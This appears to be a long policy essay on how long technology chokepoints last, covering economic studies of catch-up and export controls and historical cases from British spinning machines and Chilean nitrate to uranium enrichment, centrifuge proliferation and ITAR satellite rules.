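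A rival's substitute faces the same problem, and probably a worse one, since it often starts out no better than the original, as with Chinese pen-tip steel. A cut-off helps the rival because it gives suppliers of complements, as well as buyers, a reason to adapt to the substitute. The old technology can also help, because a buyer shut out of the newest generation can use better components and complements to get more out of the previous one.

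### What a latecomer's resources can buy

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in a 1951 essay that starting late has advantages. According to a summary in China-US Focus, latecomers can learn from advanced countries' mistakes and introduce innovations more cheaply, quickly and systematically, as Germany did when it overtook Britain in the 19th century. A latecomer to jet airliners, for example, could learn from the design flaws of the Comet, the first one in commercial service.

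A large market gives a latecomer another advantage. Teece notes that a government can force foreign innovators to license their technology to local firms by closing its market to them. Export controls that bar the foreign firm from licensing remove this option.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz is less optimistic about latecomers. According to his adoption-capacity theory, a state needs enough money to buy or build a military innovation and an organisation able to change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it. As a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies explains, the theory predicts that expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, while cheap ones threaten dominant powers. Innovations that require a lot of organisational change tend to favour first movers.

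The theory is about armed forces adopting new ways of fighting, so applying it to industry is an analogy, though a useful one. High costs do little to stop a rich rival, but poor organisation still can, for example if its toolmakers, factories and customers won't tell each other about their failures, or if officials reward announcements instead of working products.

Gerschenkron and Horowitz are partly talking about different costs. A latecomer saves on discovering what works, but it still has to build an organisation that can do the work. The advantage of backwardness should therefore be larger when invention is more expensive than production. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2018 article on military technology, Gilli and Gilli argue that production now accounts for more of the expense than it used to. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought,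 but in their view weapons have since become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money, as in China's struggle to match American fighter jets.

### Barriers of money and barriers of time

One way to compare these obstacles is by how much sooner a rival would finish if it doubled its annual spending. The barrier is mainly money if the rival would finish in roughly half the time, and mainly time if it would finish only a little sooner.

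Capital intensity is mostly a financial barrier. A government can pay for several factories at once and cover their losses, although each still takes time to build. Learning takes both money and time. More production brings more experience, but only if engineers see the results of one batch before they start the next. When pen makers tested Chinese steel, each trial took a three-month production cycle, so five rounds of correction would take fifteen months, however many pens they made in each.

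System integration takes even longer. A rival can pay several teams to try different designs. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, ten teams have a 65% chance of at least one success. But no team can test the whole system until all its parts exist, and fixing one fault often exposes another. A rival can gain tacit knowledge faster by hiring people who already have it. If they are unavailable, it has to train its own engineers, who need years of practice however large the budget is.

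Money can overcome some of the barriers that complements create, but others take time. Subsidies can persuade firms to write software or adapt machines for a new product, but customers start to trust it only after they have seen it work for a while. The rival can get around both kinds of barrier by buying the finished technology from an independent supplier.

A chokepoint that rests mainly on capital should not last long against a rich, determined state. One that rests on a long series of trials should last longer, though a persistent rival will eventually complete them. Against the second kind, a steady budget for twenty years would probably help the rival more than a huge one for five.

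### When the leader keeps moving

It is harder to judge how difficult copying will be when the technology keeps changing. On one view, the leader's continued progress protects its lead. Suppose a rival is ten years behind but advances 1.5 times as fast as the leader. It will reach the leader's current standard in under seven years but take twenty to catch up. If it only matches the leader's pace, it will never catch up.

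The opposite view is that rapid change helps latecomers, because each new generation makes some of the leader's experience and equipment obsolete. Wright's law can illustrate this too. If the leader starts with 100 units of experience and the rival with one, and each makes ten more, the rival's costs are 2.1 times the leader's. If a new generation makes nine-tenths of both sides' earlier experience useless just before those ten units, the rival's costs are only about 1.25 times the leader's.

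The disagreement is about how much carries over from one generation of the technology to the next. A chokepoint should last longer when improvements build on the leader's existing know-how, suppliers and customers, and end sooner when a new method makes them useless. A new method can still favour the leader if it depends on old skills that the rival never acquired.

The rival also does not always have to catch up fully. In seven years it would have today's technology, which may be good enough for many uses.

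## Statistical studies of catch-up, with and without access to the leader's technology

Most statistical work on catch-up covers countries that could buy the leader's machines, license its patents and hire its engineers. These studies show which technologies latecomers found hard even with help, but they can't show directly how long a chokepoint lasts, because hardly anyone was withholding technology. A smaller set of studies covers rivals that somebody was trying to stop, from Napoleonic France to present-day China.

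### Korea and Taiwan under open trade

In *Linking the technological regime to the technological catch-up* (2006), Park and Lee used American patents to study where South Korea and Taiwan caught up. They counted a country as catching up in a class of technology if its share of the patents in that class rose. Catch-up was more likely where the country already had a stock of patents and where the technology turned over quickly. They measured turnover by the age of the patents that new patents cited, because when inventors mostly cite work from the last few years, older knowledge no longer matters much.

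Different factors determined how fast a country caught up once it had started. Lee's summary of the results in *Catch-up in Productivity and Innovation among Korea, Taiwan, Japan* gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Progress was faster where latecomers had better access to the knowledge of G7 countries, measured by how often they cited those countries' patents, and where inventors kept building on their own earlier patents. The share of patents held by firms that patented persistently, a rough sign of how much accumulated experience matters, did not reliably predict whether catch-up happened.

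Jung and Lee (2010), in *Sectoral systems of innovation and productivity catch-up*, compared the productivity of Korean and Japanese companies. They used total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given combination of inputs such as labour and capital. With the Japanese average in each industry set at 100, the Korean average across all industries rose from 62 in 1985 to 91 in 2004. Lee's figures show how much this varied by industry:

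| Industry | 1985 | 1995 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery | 24 | 75 | 97 |
| Motor vehicles | 39 | 75 | 88 |
| Chemicals | 73 | 91 | 81 |
| Instruments | 34 | 73 | 61 |
| Primary metals | 67 | 89 | 61 |

Jung and Lee found that Korean firms caught up more where engineers could write the technology down and where much of it came inside imported equipment. They argue that this is why electronics firms caught up more than carmakers, which depend more on tacit knowledge. But their measure of how explicit the knowledge is, patents per unit of research spending, is crude. By that measure, knowledge in instruments was slightly more explicit than in cars in 2000, yet Korean instrument makers were much further behind. The last three rows of the table show that a country can lose ground after nearly catching up.

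Access to equipment matters most for chokepoints. A Korean factory could match a Japanese one by buying good machines, but it then depended on whoever made them. Making the machines is often harder. Kim and Lee (2008) studied why latecomers struggle in capital goods, particularly machine tools, and found that one reason is that they lack the tacit knowledge toolmakers build up by working with their customers. Export controls on equipment therefore block the route that worked best for Korea and leave the rival with the harder task of making its own machines.

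### How much memory-chip makers learned from one another

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how much production experience stayed private among makers of DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working memory. They used quarterly sales for 32 firms and seven DRAM generations from 1974 to 1992. Firms don't publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares using a standard model of competition.

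A chipmaker's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. In the early days of a new chip, as much as 90% of output could be faulty, and experience could bring that below 10%. Each chip made by another company added roughly a third as much to a firm's experience as a chip the firm made itself. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so firms gained more experience from other companies' production than from their own.

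This knowledge spread between countries as easily as between firms in the same country. Japanese companies learned at the same rate as everyone else, although some American observers believed they were learning faster. Experience with one generation of chips also helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a carry-over in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak in both.

A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several kinds of chip at once. It also found that firms learned most at the start of a chip's life. If so, a rival that enters early in a new generation has less catching up to do than one that enters late.

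Irwin and Klenow's results suggest that learning alone makes a weak chokepoint, but they don't show how knowledge moved between companies. Engineers may have carried it when they changed jobs, or it may have spread through joint ventures or informal talk. Export controls can block some of these channels, so a firm under controls may learn far less than a third as much from its rivals' production as from its own.

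### Ten generations of lithography equipment

Adner and Kapoor also measured how much each change of machine depended on complements across their ten lithography generations. The two main complements are the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Adner and Kapoor interviewed 32 industry experts and counted trade-press articles about problems with masks and resists for each new generation. They also calculated how much the old machines improved after the new ones went on sale. The table gives the time from a new generation's first sale until it outsold the old one.

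| | Old machines improved little | Old machines improved a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and resists ready | 3 years on average (four cases) | 7 years (one case) |
| Masks and resists not ready | Never (two cases) | More than 11 years on average (three cases, one of which had not taken over by the study's end) |

The change to the DUV 248 generation, one of the slow cases, took eleven years. Its shorter wavelength required a new kind of resist, and conference papers about the problem peaked six years after the machine's launch. Sales rose sharply as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask reduced the smallest feature the old machines could print from 500 to 350 nanometres. The fastest changes came when the new generation could use existing masks and resists.

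These are only ten cases from one industry. The measure of improvement is also partly circular, because it counts everything the old machines gained after the new ones appeared, and an old generation that stayed in use longer had more time to improve. Still, the complements explain much that the machines' own performance does not.

A rival that copies an existing machine has an advantage over an inventor because the masks and resists the machine needs already exist. Chipmakers might adopt a good copy fairly quickly if they can still buy the masks and resists.

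### Why fast-moving technologies might favour latecomers

Park and Lee found that Korea and Taiwan were more likely to catch up where technology changed fastest. This fits poorly with the common claim that rapid technological change protects the leader.

Part of the explanation is that the age of cited patents measures how quickly old knowledge loses its value, not how quickly products improve. A field can advance rapidly while still building on decades of earlier work, and its patents would then keep citing old ones. Korea and Taiwan seem to have benefited because the leaders' older experience stopped being useful.

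Memory chips fit this explanation well, since little of what firms learned from one generation carried over to the next. According to *Making a Technological Catch-up* (Lee, 2005), when Samsung entered the business in the early 1980s, the Korean government wanted companies to begin with the simplest chips, which stored about a thousand bits. Samsung skipped several generations and began with 64,000-bit chips, just as the rest of the industry was moving to them.

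Leaders may also react badly to a change of technology. *Catching-up during technological windows of opportunity* (Giachetti and Mensah, 2023) reviews the reasons. Market leaders pay most attention to the products they know, and they worry that a new product will take sales from the old one. Some large companies adapt, but many move more slowly than smaller competitors.

The most important explanation for chokepoints is that Korean firms could buy much of what they needed for each new generation. Lee argues that access to foreign knowledge is critical at every stage of catch-up, whether through imported equipment, licences, foreign investment or hiring key researchers. If the leader withholds new equipment, fast change could hinder catch-up rather than help it, because each generation would make the rival's old experience less useful and the rival couldn't buy the machines for the next one.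 Park and Lee's data can't be used to test this, because Korea and Taiwan kept most of their access.

The result also comes from two countries at a time when electronics was growing quickly, and a few large conglomerates filed most of Korea's patents. It may apply mainly to electronics.

Lee (2024), in *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea*, recounts how Korea eventually moved into slower-changing fields, but rich economies still tend to dominate them. Jee and Hötte (2025), in *From catch-up to frontier*, give biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and advanced materials as examples, and note that innovation in these fields takes long experience in basic research. A moving frontier should therefore protect a leader in such fields better than it protects one in memory chips.

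### Cotton spinning behind Napoleon's blockade

In the middle of the 18th century, the British and French cotton industries were much alike. Britain mechanised cotton spinning late in the century, and until 1843 it banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The French still obtained blueprints and the help of some English and Irish engineers. Two British manufacturers predicted in 1786 that foreigners might get the machines but would lack Britain's experience in using them. In 1790 France had only about 900 spinning jennies, an early kind of spinning machine, while Britain had about 18,000.

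The Napoleonic Wars then gave French spinners some protection. Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Europe, but traders got round the blockade by taking detours, which made British yarn much more expensive in northern France and only slightly more expensive in the south. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to measure how protection affected the industry.

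Regions with more protection built much more spinning capacity. A region at the 75th percentile of protection added more capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference was about as large as the average region's total capacity at the end of the blockade. The advantage outlasted the war. According to the 2015 version of Juhász's paper, each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra spindles by 1840 and five or six by 1887. Regions with more spinning also had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but not later.

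The study compares regions of France, all of which were subject to Britain's ban on exporting machines, so it measures the effect of keeping British yarn out of France and can't show how much the machine ban slowed the French down. In a comparison between regions, spinning that moved from one part of France to another can also look like growth, and spinning in some southern regions did shrink in the long run. But French cotton exports rose substantially after the war, even compared with Britain's, which suggests that the industry as a whole became more competitive.

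An early jenny also cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so a French spinner needed customers and practice far more than capital. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász cautioned against using the result to argue for protection today, when multinational companies can move technology and people much more easily. Export controls aim to stop that movement, so the French case may be a better guide to a country under controls than to one that trades freely.

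### What Chinese firms did after the 2007 controls

The most careful study of a modern export control is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. The study compared Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 removed categories, and followed them until 2013.

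The controls cut the affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States by about 90% relative to the comparison group, and their imports of those products from all countries by 55%. Other foreign suppliers evidently didn't fill the gap. When officials decided which products to exempt, they considered whether other countries sold them, so the products that stayed on the list may have been particularly hard to replace.

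The same firms increased their research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patent applications. They patented more in both controlled and unrelated technologies, which suggests that many were adapting their products as well as replacing lost inputs. Private firms drove the increase. Sales at the affected firms fell by about 3%.

Chinese companies that made the controlled products themselves responded more narrowly. Their patent applications in those technologies rose by 361%, with no significant increase elsewhere. The rise was from a very small base, since the estimates imply that a hundred such suppliers together filed about two related applications a year before and about nine after.

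That result also has a problem with its sample. The tax records that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues applied the 2014 network to earlier years. Companies that had tried to make a controlled product and failed by 2014 might be missing from that network, and leaving them out would make the response look stronger than it was.

The results for importers are more robust, but they vary with the method. In a comparison that paired each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the patent results held up, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Patent applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also increased, so the firms were not just filing copies of foreign inventions. The study leaves open whether any of this led to lasting improvements in technology or large gains in productivity.

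### What happened to companies on the Entity List

More recent American controls often target particular companies. American firms need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the Entity List, and officials usually refuse it. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matches 732 Chinese companies and institutions from this list and two related ones to records of who supplied whom. It then compares American suppliers that lost a customer with similar firms in the same industry that did not.

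The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue and employment fell too. They often stopped selling to Chinese customers who weren't on any list, probably because they feared the goods would be passed on. They did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries over the next three years.

The Chinese companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their existing non-U.S. suppliers gained revenue. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more lithography machines to the targeted companies until the Dutch government restricted its exports several years later. Independent suppliers clearly weakened the control in this case, the opposite of what happened in 2007. The new links with Chinese suppliers are weaker evidence of catch-up, because the records don't show how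 good those suppliers' products were.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at the listed companies' accounts from 2012 to 2024. Being listed reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on measures of a firm's ability to pay its debts, so the typical listed firm survived.

The paper's literature review cites four studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that listing increased patenting, research intensity or other measures of innovation. Higher research intensity is compatible with the shrinking revenue, because intensity is research spending divided by revenue. If a firm's revenue falls from 100 to 42 and its research spending falls from 10 to 8, its intensity nearly doubles even though it is doing less research. This doesn't explain the higher patent counts.

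Some of the lost revenue may also have moved to other firms. Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether listed firms set up new companies to get round the controls or to hold their patents. Another study they cite found more innovation among firms in the same business groups as listed ones. Those firms may have been preparing to be listed themselves, or they may have taken over some of the listed firms' work, in which case the listed firms' accounts would overstate the harm from the controls.

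### Do export controls speed up catch-up?

Officials and companies disagree publicly about the effect of US export controls. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said in 2024 that the controls were working and that Chinese technology was years behind. René Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, warned in 2025 that they force other countries' technology ecosystems to mature.

The evidence that controls increase a rival's effort to catch up is fairly good. The French spinners, the Chinese importers and the listed companies in several studies all responded this way. This fits the argument that a ban gives domestic producers a home market.

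The argument that controls cause delay is that they make a rival's catch-up effort less effective. Korea caught up fastest where it could import equipment, and a control takes that equipment away. Firms that lose half their revenue also have less money for research and fewer orders to learn from. Suppose a control leads firms to spend 49% more on research, as in Liu and colleagues' main estimate. If losing foreign machines and advice makes each yuan achieve a third less, progress continues at its old pace, and any greater loss slows it. None of these studies measures how much each yuan achieves, so they can't settle whether controls cause delay.

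What the control covers probably matters a lot. Blocking a finished product gives the rival's producers a protected market and leaves them free to buy foreign machinery, whereas blocking the machinery makes all their work harder and helps only the companies trying to build their own machines. Juhász's study is about a finished product, and Liu and colleagues' list mixes many types of goods, so neither isolates the effect of withholding the most advanced production equipment.

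The comparisons also measure only the difference between firms that a control hit and firms that it missed. If the control alarms a government into funding a whole industry, both groups benefit and the comparison misses the effect. Such funding could be the most important response in China. But if affected firms hire engineers away from unaffected ones, the comparison shows extra innovation even though the country has gained little.

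Controls may also slow the leader. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a debate run by the Washington think tank CSIS, one contributor argues that controls reduce the profits of the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Lower profits could lead to less research and slower technological progress. Crosignani and colleagues also found that profits fell, but they found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, so the concern about slower progress is reasonable but has little evidence behind it.

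Both sides may also be right, because a control could make the rival take longer to match the leader's best product and still lead it to get an adequate one sooner.

### What patents and market shares miss

These studies mostly track patents, sales or productivity, none of which measures leverage directly. A patent application shows that somebody tried something new, but not that a factory can make the product reliably, and it leaves out tacit knowledge almost by definition. Firms working on a sensitive substitute may also keep it secret, in which case patents would understate their progress.

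Patent counts also depend on the rules for filing. Korea has a lesser type of patent, the utility model, for minor improvements. Jee and Hötte report that when the government replaced detailed examination of utility models with a simple formal check in 1999, the number granted surged and some applicants abused the system. Anyone using the counts alone would have mistaken this surge for a burst of innovation. The government restored the examination in 2006. Utility models still have some value, since Jee and Hötte also found that Korea's US patents were more influential when they built on earlier utility models.

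Market share can overstate or understate a supplier's leverage. It overstated the leverage of foreign mills that kept nearly all of China's market for pen-tip steel after a Chinese mill had learned to make it. It understates American leverage when officials refuse export licences for sales to a restricted company. The American share of the company's purchases collapses, even if it needs the product as badly as before and is drawing on its stockpile. Productivity can hide dependence on suppliers. Korean electronics firms had almost matched their Japanese competitors' productivity by 2004, partly by using machines that they couldn't make themselves.

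## Historical cases in which the leverage was lost

Case histories can show a supplier's hold on its buyers from start to finish, while patents and market shares are poor measures of leverage. Britain lost this kind of hold over spinning machinery, Chile over nitrate, and the United States over enriched uranium and, for some years, satellites. In hindsight, it is easy to find factors that fit each outcome, so factors that would have predicted the opposite are often more informative.

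### Britain's spinning machines

Parliament first banned craftsmen from emigrating in 1719, when it was mainly worried about losing ironfounders and watchmakers. France kept recruiting craftsmen. John Holker, a Catholic and Jacobite born near Manchester, spent several decades helping the French government learn English methods, obtain samples of tools and entice experienced workmen across the Channel. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts that Britain responded with a series of laws that banned the export of essential tools and machines and restricted skilled workers' travel. After the middle of the century, both the spies and the laws mainly targeted textiles.

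Britain's exact share of the world's machine spinning is uncertain, but in 1790 Britain had about twenty times as many jennies as France, and the United States had hardly any working machinery. Samuel Slater, who helped change that, had served an apprenticeship at a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York, hiding his trade and carrying no drawings. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had bought American copies of Arkwright's machines, but they worked too poorly to use. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and the mill was spinning cotton by December 1790.

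Within about a year, the Americans had a production tool built from one person's memory, but reaching commercial scale took much longer. The United States had built only about 15 cotton mills by the start of 1808, when an American embargo was cutting off most trade with Britain. By the end of 1809, 62 were operating. As in Napoleon's France, the industry expanded quickly once British goods stopped arriving. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, found that markets and technical constraints, as well as British obstruction, influenced what Americans adopted and when.

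*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that Britain's bans on artisan emigration and machinery exports became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance for it. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery until 1843, so for almost twenty years a machine maker could legally go abroad and build machines that he could not freely export from Britain. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained that the policy sacrificed machine makers for the supposed benefit of machine users. His *On the Exportation of Machinery* gives the official reason as fear that foreigners would compete using Britain's own improved machines.

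After independence, Americans resented relying on British manufactured goods and trading on unequal terms, and from the 1780s they founded societies to attract skilled immigrants. They would probably have wanted their own mills even if Britain had sold them the machines, so the bans do not seem to have been their main motive. Britain also lost less than Slater's story suggests. It could no longer keep machine spinning from others, but it remained the leading exporter of cotton goods throughout the 19th century.

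Low capital intensity and modest system integration predicted the failure of the bans, because carpenters and smiths could build the machines fairly cheaply. So did the weak complements, since Americans could already get raw cotton, water power and customers. The other three factors would have led an observer in 1789 to expect the bans to work, because Britain had no independent competitor, the young United States had little money and few trained mechanics, and good spinning depended heavily on experience. But that experience gave little protection, because skilled workers could take it abroad. How easily know-how could travel predicted the outcome in this case better than any of the six factors.

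### Chile's nitrate

Chile's nitrate came from natural deposits, which no rival could copy. Farmers used it as fertiliser and armies needed it for explosives. Chile had won the richest deposits from Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883. By the 1890s it supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used in the world, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, and in 1913 it still supplied more than half.

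Germany replaced Chilean nitrate with nitrogen from the air, which plants can't use directly. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber built an apparatus that combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, using high pressure, high temperature and a catalyst. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF then had to find a catalyst cheaper than Haber's osmium and build large steel vessels that hot hydrogen would not weaken. Their first factory opened in September 1913, four years after Haber built his laboratory apparatus.

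This effort began before anyone had withheld any nitrate. Chemists worried that the deposits would run out, and buyers had good reason to want another source because Chilean producers had formed a series of cartels to limit output and raise prices (Carrera Galleguillos, 2020, *Quasi-experiments in Competition and Public Policy*), and the Chilean state taxed every shipment. Like the hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model, Chile was collecting part of what its product was worth to buyers, which increased the reward for developing a substitute.

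When war broke out in 1914, the British navy stopped Chilean nitrate from reaching Germany, although Chile was neutral and willing to sell it. Britain thus held a chokepoint at sea on a product it did not make. Germany rapidly expanded its synthetic processes and turned ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. Its enemies could still buy from Chile, despite submarine attacks on the ships, so they had less need for a substitute. After the war they struggled to catch up with Germany in high-pressure chemistry, the technology that had broken Chile's hold.

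In peacetime, synthetic nitrogen became a growing commercial threat to Chile's nitrate industry. Around 1930, Chile reorganised the industry into a single trust to compete, as Time's *Business & Finance* reported. The industry collapsed in the early 1930s, when the Great Depression was also destroying demand. Chile had lost its leverage over Germany early in the First World War, but the commercial decline took nearly two decades. *Fertilizer for Victory*, a paper on the trade during the Second World War, describes an industry that had recovered from bankruptcy and was still important to American farmers.

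Chile's hold on nitrate looked very secure when judged by mineral supply alone, because there was no comparable deposit elsewhere. Even if someone had considered synthetic ammonia, most of the factors would have wrongly suggested that Chile's leverage would last. The plants were expensive, BASF needed years of trial and error, and many demanding parts had to work together at high pressure. The best sign that the leverage could be lost was the rival's resources, since Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry. Another sign was that farmers and explosives makers could use nitrogen from either source.

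High capital costs may even have hurt Chile. A wartime government will pay for a factory without asking whether it can compete in peacetime, and once that money is spent, the factory can undercut Chile after the war.

### America's enriched uranium

The United States built three huge plants to enrich uranium for bombs, and later used them to supply power reactors. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and most reactors need 2% to 4%. Customers sent in natural uranium and paid to have it enriched. The Soviet Union, Britain and France could also enrich uranium, but in the early 1970s only the United States did so for others on a large scale, according to a 1975 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

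For years the United States sold uranium enrichment on generous terms. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, describes contracts that let a utility order as much as it needed, up to a limit, with no minimum purchase and a ceiling on the price. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, abolished the ceiling and required customers to sign eight years before their first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. The Commission wanted firm orders to plan by, and it hoped private American companies would build the next plants.

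European utilities showed little interest at first, partly because they expected to have suppliers of their own. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had agreed to develop enrichment together in the Treaty of Almelo, which Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* dates to March 1970. Their company was Urenco, and France was leading a second group, Eurodif, with Spain, Italy, Belgium and later Iran. At the end of May 1974, the Commission expected Western Europe to request fuel for seven reactors, but by the deadline a month later it had 33 requests. GAO could not fully explain the rush, but suggested that delays at Urenco and larger nuclear programmes after the oil crisis had contributed.

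The Commission now had requests to fuel 364,000 megawatts of reactors, but its plants could supply at most 320,000. It stopped signing long-term contracts and had to decide who would go without. If it had served customers in order, Western Europe would have received one of its 33 contracts, and Japan 25 of its 27. Officials instead moved some of Japan's contracts to other customers. They also signed with Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour presidential promises. Another 45 foreign requests received contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as fuel. President Nixon promised to supply these customers even without that approval, but a utility planning a reactor now had good reason to want a second supplier.

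This closing of the order book likely helped both European companies find customers and money. Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium companies, goes further and writes that it forced foreign governments to develop competing plants, but by GAO's account, plans for both companies were already firming up before the closure. The United States had run out of capacity and was not trying to coerce anyone. But buyers who fear for their supply have much the same reason to leave whether the cause is a threat or bad planning. GAO warned that the United States might lose the influence over other countries' nuclear policies that came with being the dominant supplier.

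By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich almost twice as much uranium as it needed, and about three-quarters of the excess capacity was American. The Atomic Energy Commission had forecast 1.2 million megawatts of nuclear power in the United States by 2000, but American utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978. The Commission's contracts, designed to secure demand, left utilities with more enriched uranium than they could use, so they resold it below the government's price. The government also had to pay more than a billion dollars for electricity it had ordered and no longer needed. Meanwhile, Eurodif, Urenco and the Soviet exporter were all competing for the government's customers.

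In about eleven years, the United States went from a near-monopoly on uranium enrichment to struggling to match other suppliers' prices, and the decline continued. The privatised American enrichment company closed its obsolete plants and went bankrupt. The United States came to rely on enriched uranium from Russia's state nuclear company, which controls about 40% of the world market, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*.

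Capital intensity was the most misleading predictor. In the early 1970s the Commission put the cost of each new plant at about $1.5 billion, more than private American companies were willing to risk, but European governments shared the cost. Learning and system integration protected the leader less than they seemed to, because Britain and France had already enriched uranium for their own use. The rivals' resources correctly predicted the loss of leverage, as did the presence of an independent supplier, since the Soviet Union was already offering Western Europe and Japan slightly lower prices and easier terms. Complements gave little protection because a reactor could use uranium from any competent enricher. Buyers escaped by switching to new European suppliers, one of which copied the old technology while the other adopted a newer one.

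### How few people can build a centrifuge

The newer technology was the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins so fast that the heavier form of uranium collects near its wall. It uses much less electricity than the older American method and works in small units, so a country can start with a small plant.

Knowledge of the centrifuge spread partly through people, as knowledge of spinning had. German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet army had captured helped perfect the basic design in 1953, and they went home three years later knowing how it worked. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt the machine in the United States, and the American government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. The government then persuaded other Western countries to make their centrifuge research secret, but the reports were already circulating.

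Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used the history of centrifuge programmes in 20 countries to argue that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) reports that 14 of the 20 countries developed centrifuges good enough for a weapons programme without such help, though Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives the count as 13. Where the dates are known, getting a basic design ready for mass production took 25 months on average, and most programmes took between one and three years.

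The American and British centrifuge programmes that began in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each. Their engineers had almost no relevant experience and worked with equipment like that in a college machine shop, yet they had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme, but it started with three people and never had more than six. For its first pilot plant, Britain hired unskilled workers to make parts on an assembly line. Kemp estimates that the centrifuges for a small weapons programme would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars, not counting the building, pipes and control systems.

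These figures describe countries that succeeded, so they can't show how often an attempt fails. Most of the early programmes were also in countries with good universities and plenty of engineering firms nearby, so a team of 15 in Britain could draw on much more than its own skills. However, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the same history, concludes that the later cases of Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit or questionable foreign purchases.

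Kemp replies that foreign help was sometimes a hindrance. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist, stole plans for an advanced centrifuge from a Dutch contractor and brought them to Pakistan. The centrifuge was very difficult to make, and the plans lacked essential manufacturing details. Pakistan's machine performed worse than those that independent programmes usually built. Khan later sold the same design to others. Kemp thinks that Pakistan and several of these buyers would almost certainly have succeeded alone with a simpler machine. That is plausible, but none of them worked independently for long enough to prove it.

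Organisation was the main remaining obstacle. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, which Horowitz's theory would predict. Kemp also says the controls weakened because the technology stood still while the world's engineers improved. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he still thinks controls are useful for slowing the spread of high-performance centrifuges.

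The same technology can be a weak chokepoint for one purpose and a strong one for another. A government that wants a few bombs can accept crude machines at almost any cost per unit, so capital intensity, learning depth and system integration are all fairly low. A company selling reactor fuel needs machines that run cheaply for years. The United States had built a working centrifuge with a tiny team in the early 1960s, but by 1985 it had spent about $2.8 billion on a commercial centrifuge plant that it never finished. A working design was clearly a long way from a competitive industry, although technical difficulty does not explain the whole failure. The United States gave up partly because demand was falling and a laser method looked promising.

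### America's satellites

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. Investigators later accused the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes of helping China find the causes of this and an earlier failure, and said this help might also have improved China's missiles. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. The State Department took over their licensing from the Commerce Department in March 1999, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2000). It then became very difficult for customers to launch a satellite containing American parts on a Chinese rocket.

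American export controls gave satellite customers and competitors the motive to avoid American products. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that China charged as much as 40% less than Western competitors to launch a European satellite. An executive at the component maker Com Dev told Via Satellite (*ITAR*, 2008) that the company had bought many American parts before 1999 but had since cut back because of licensing delays.

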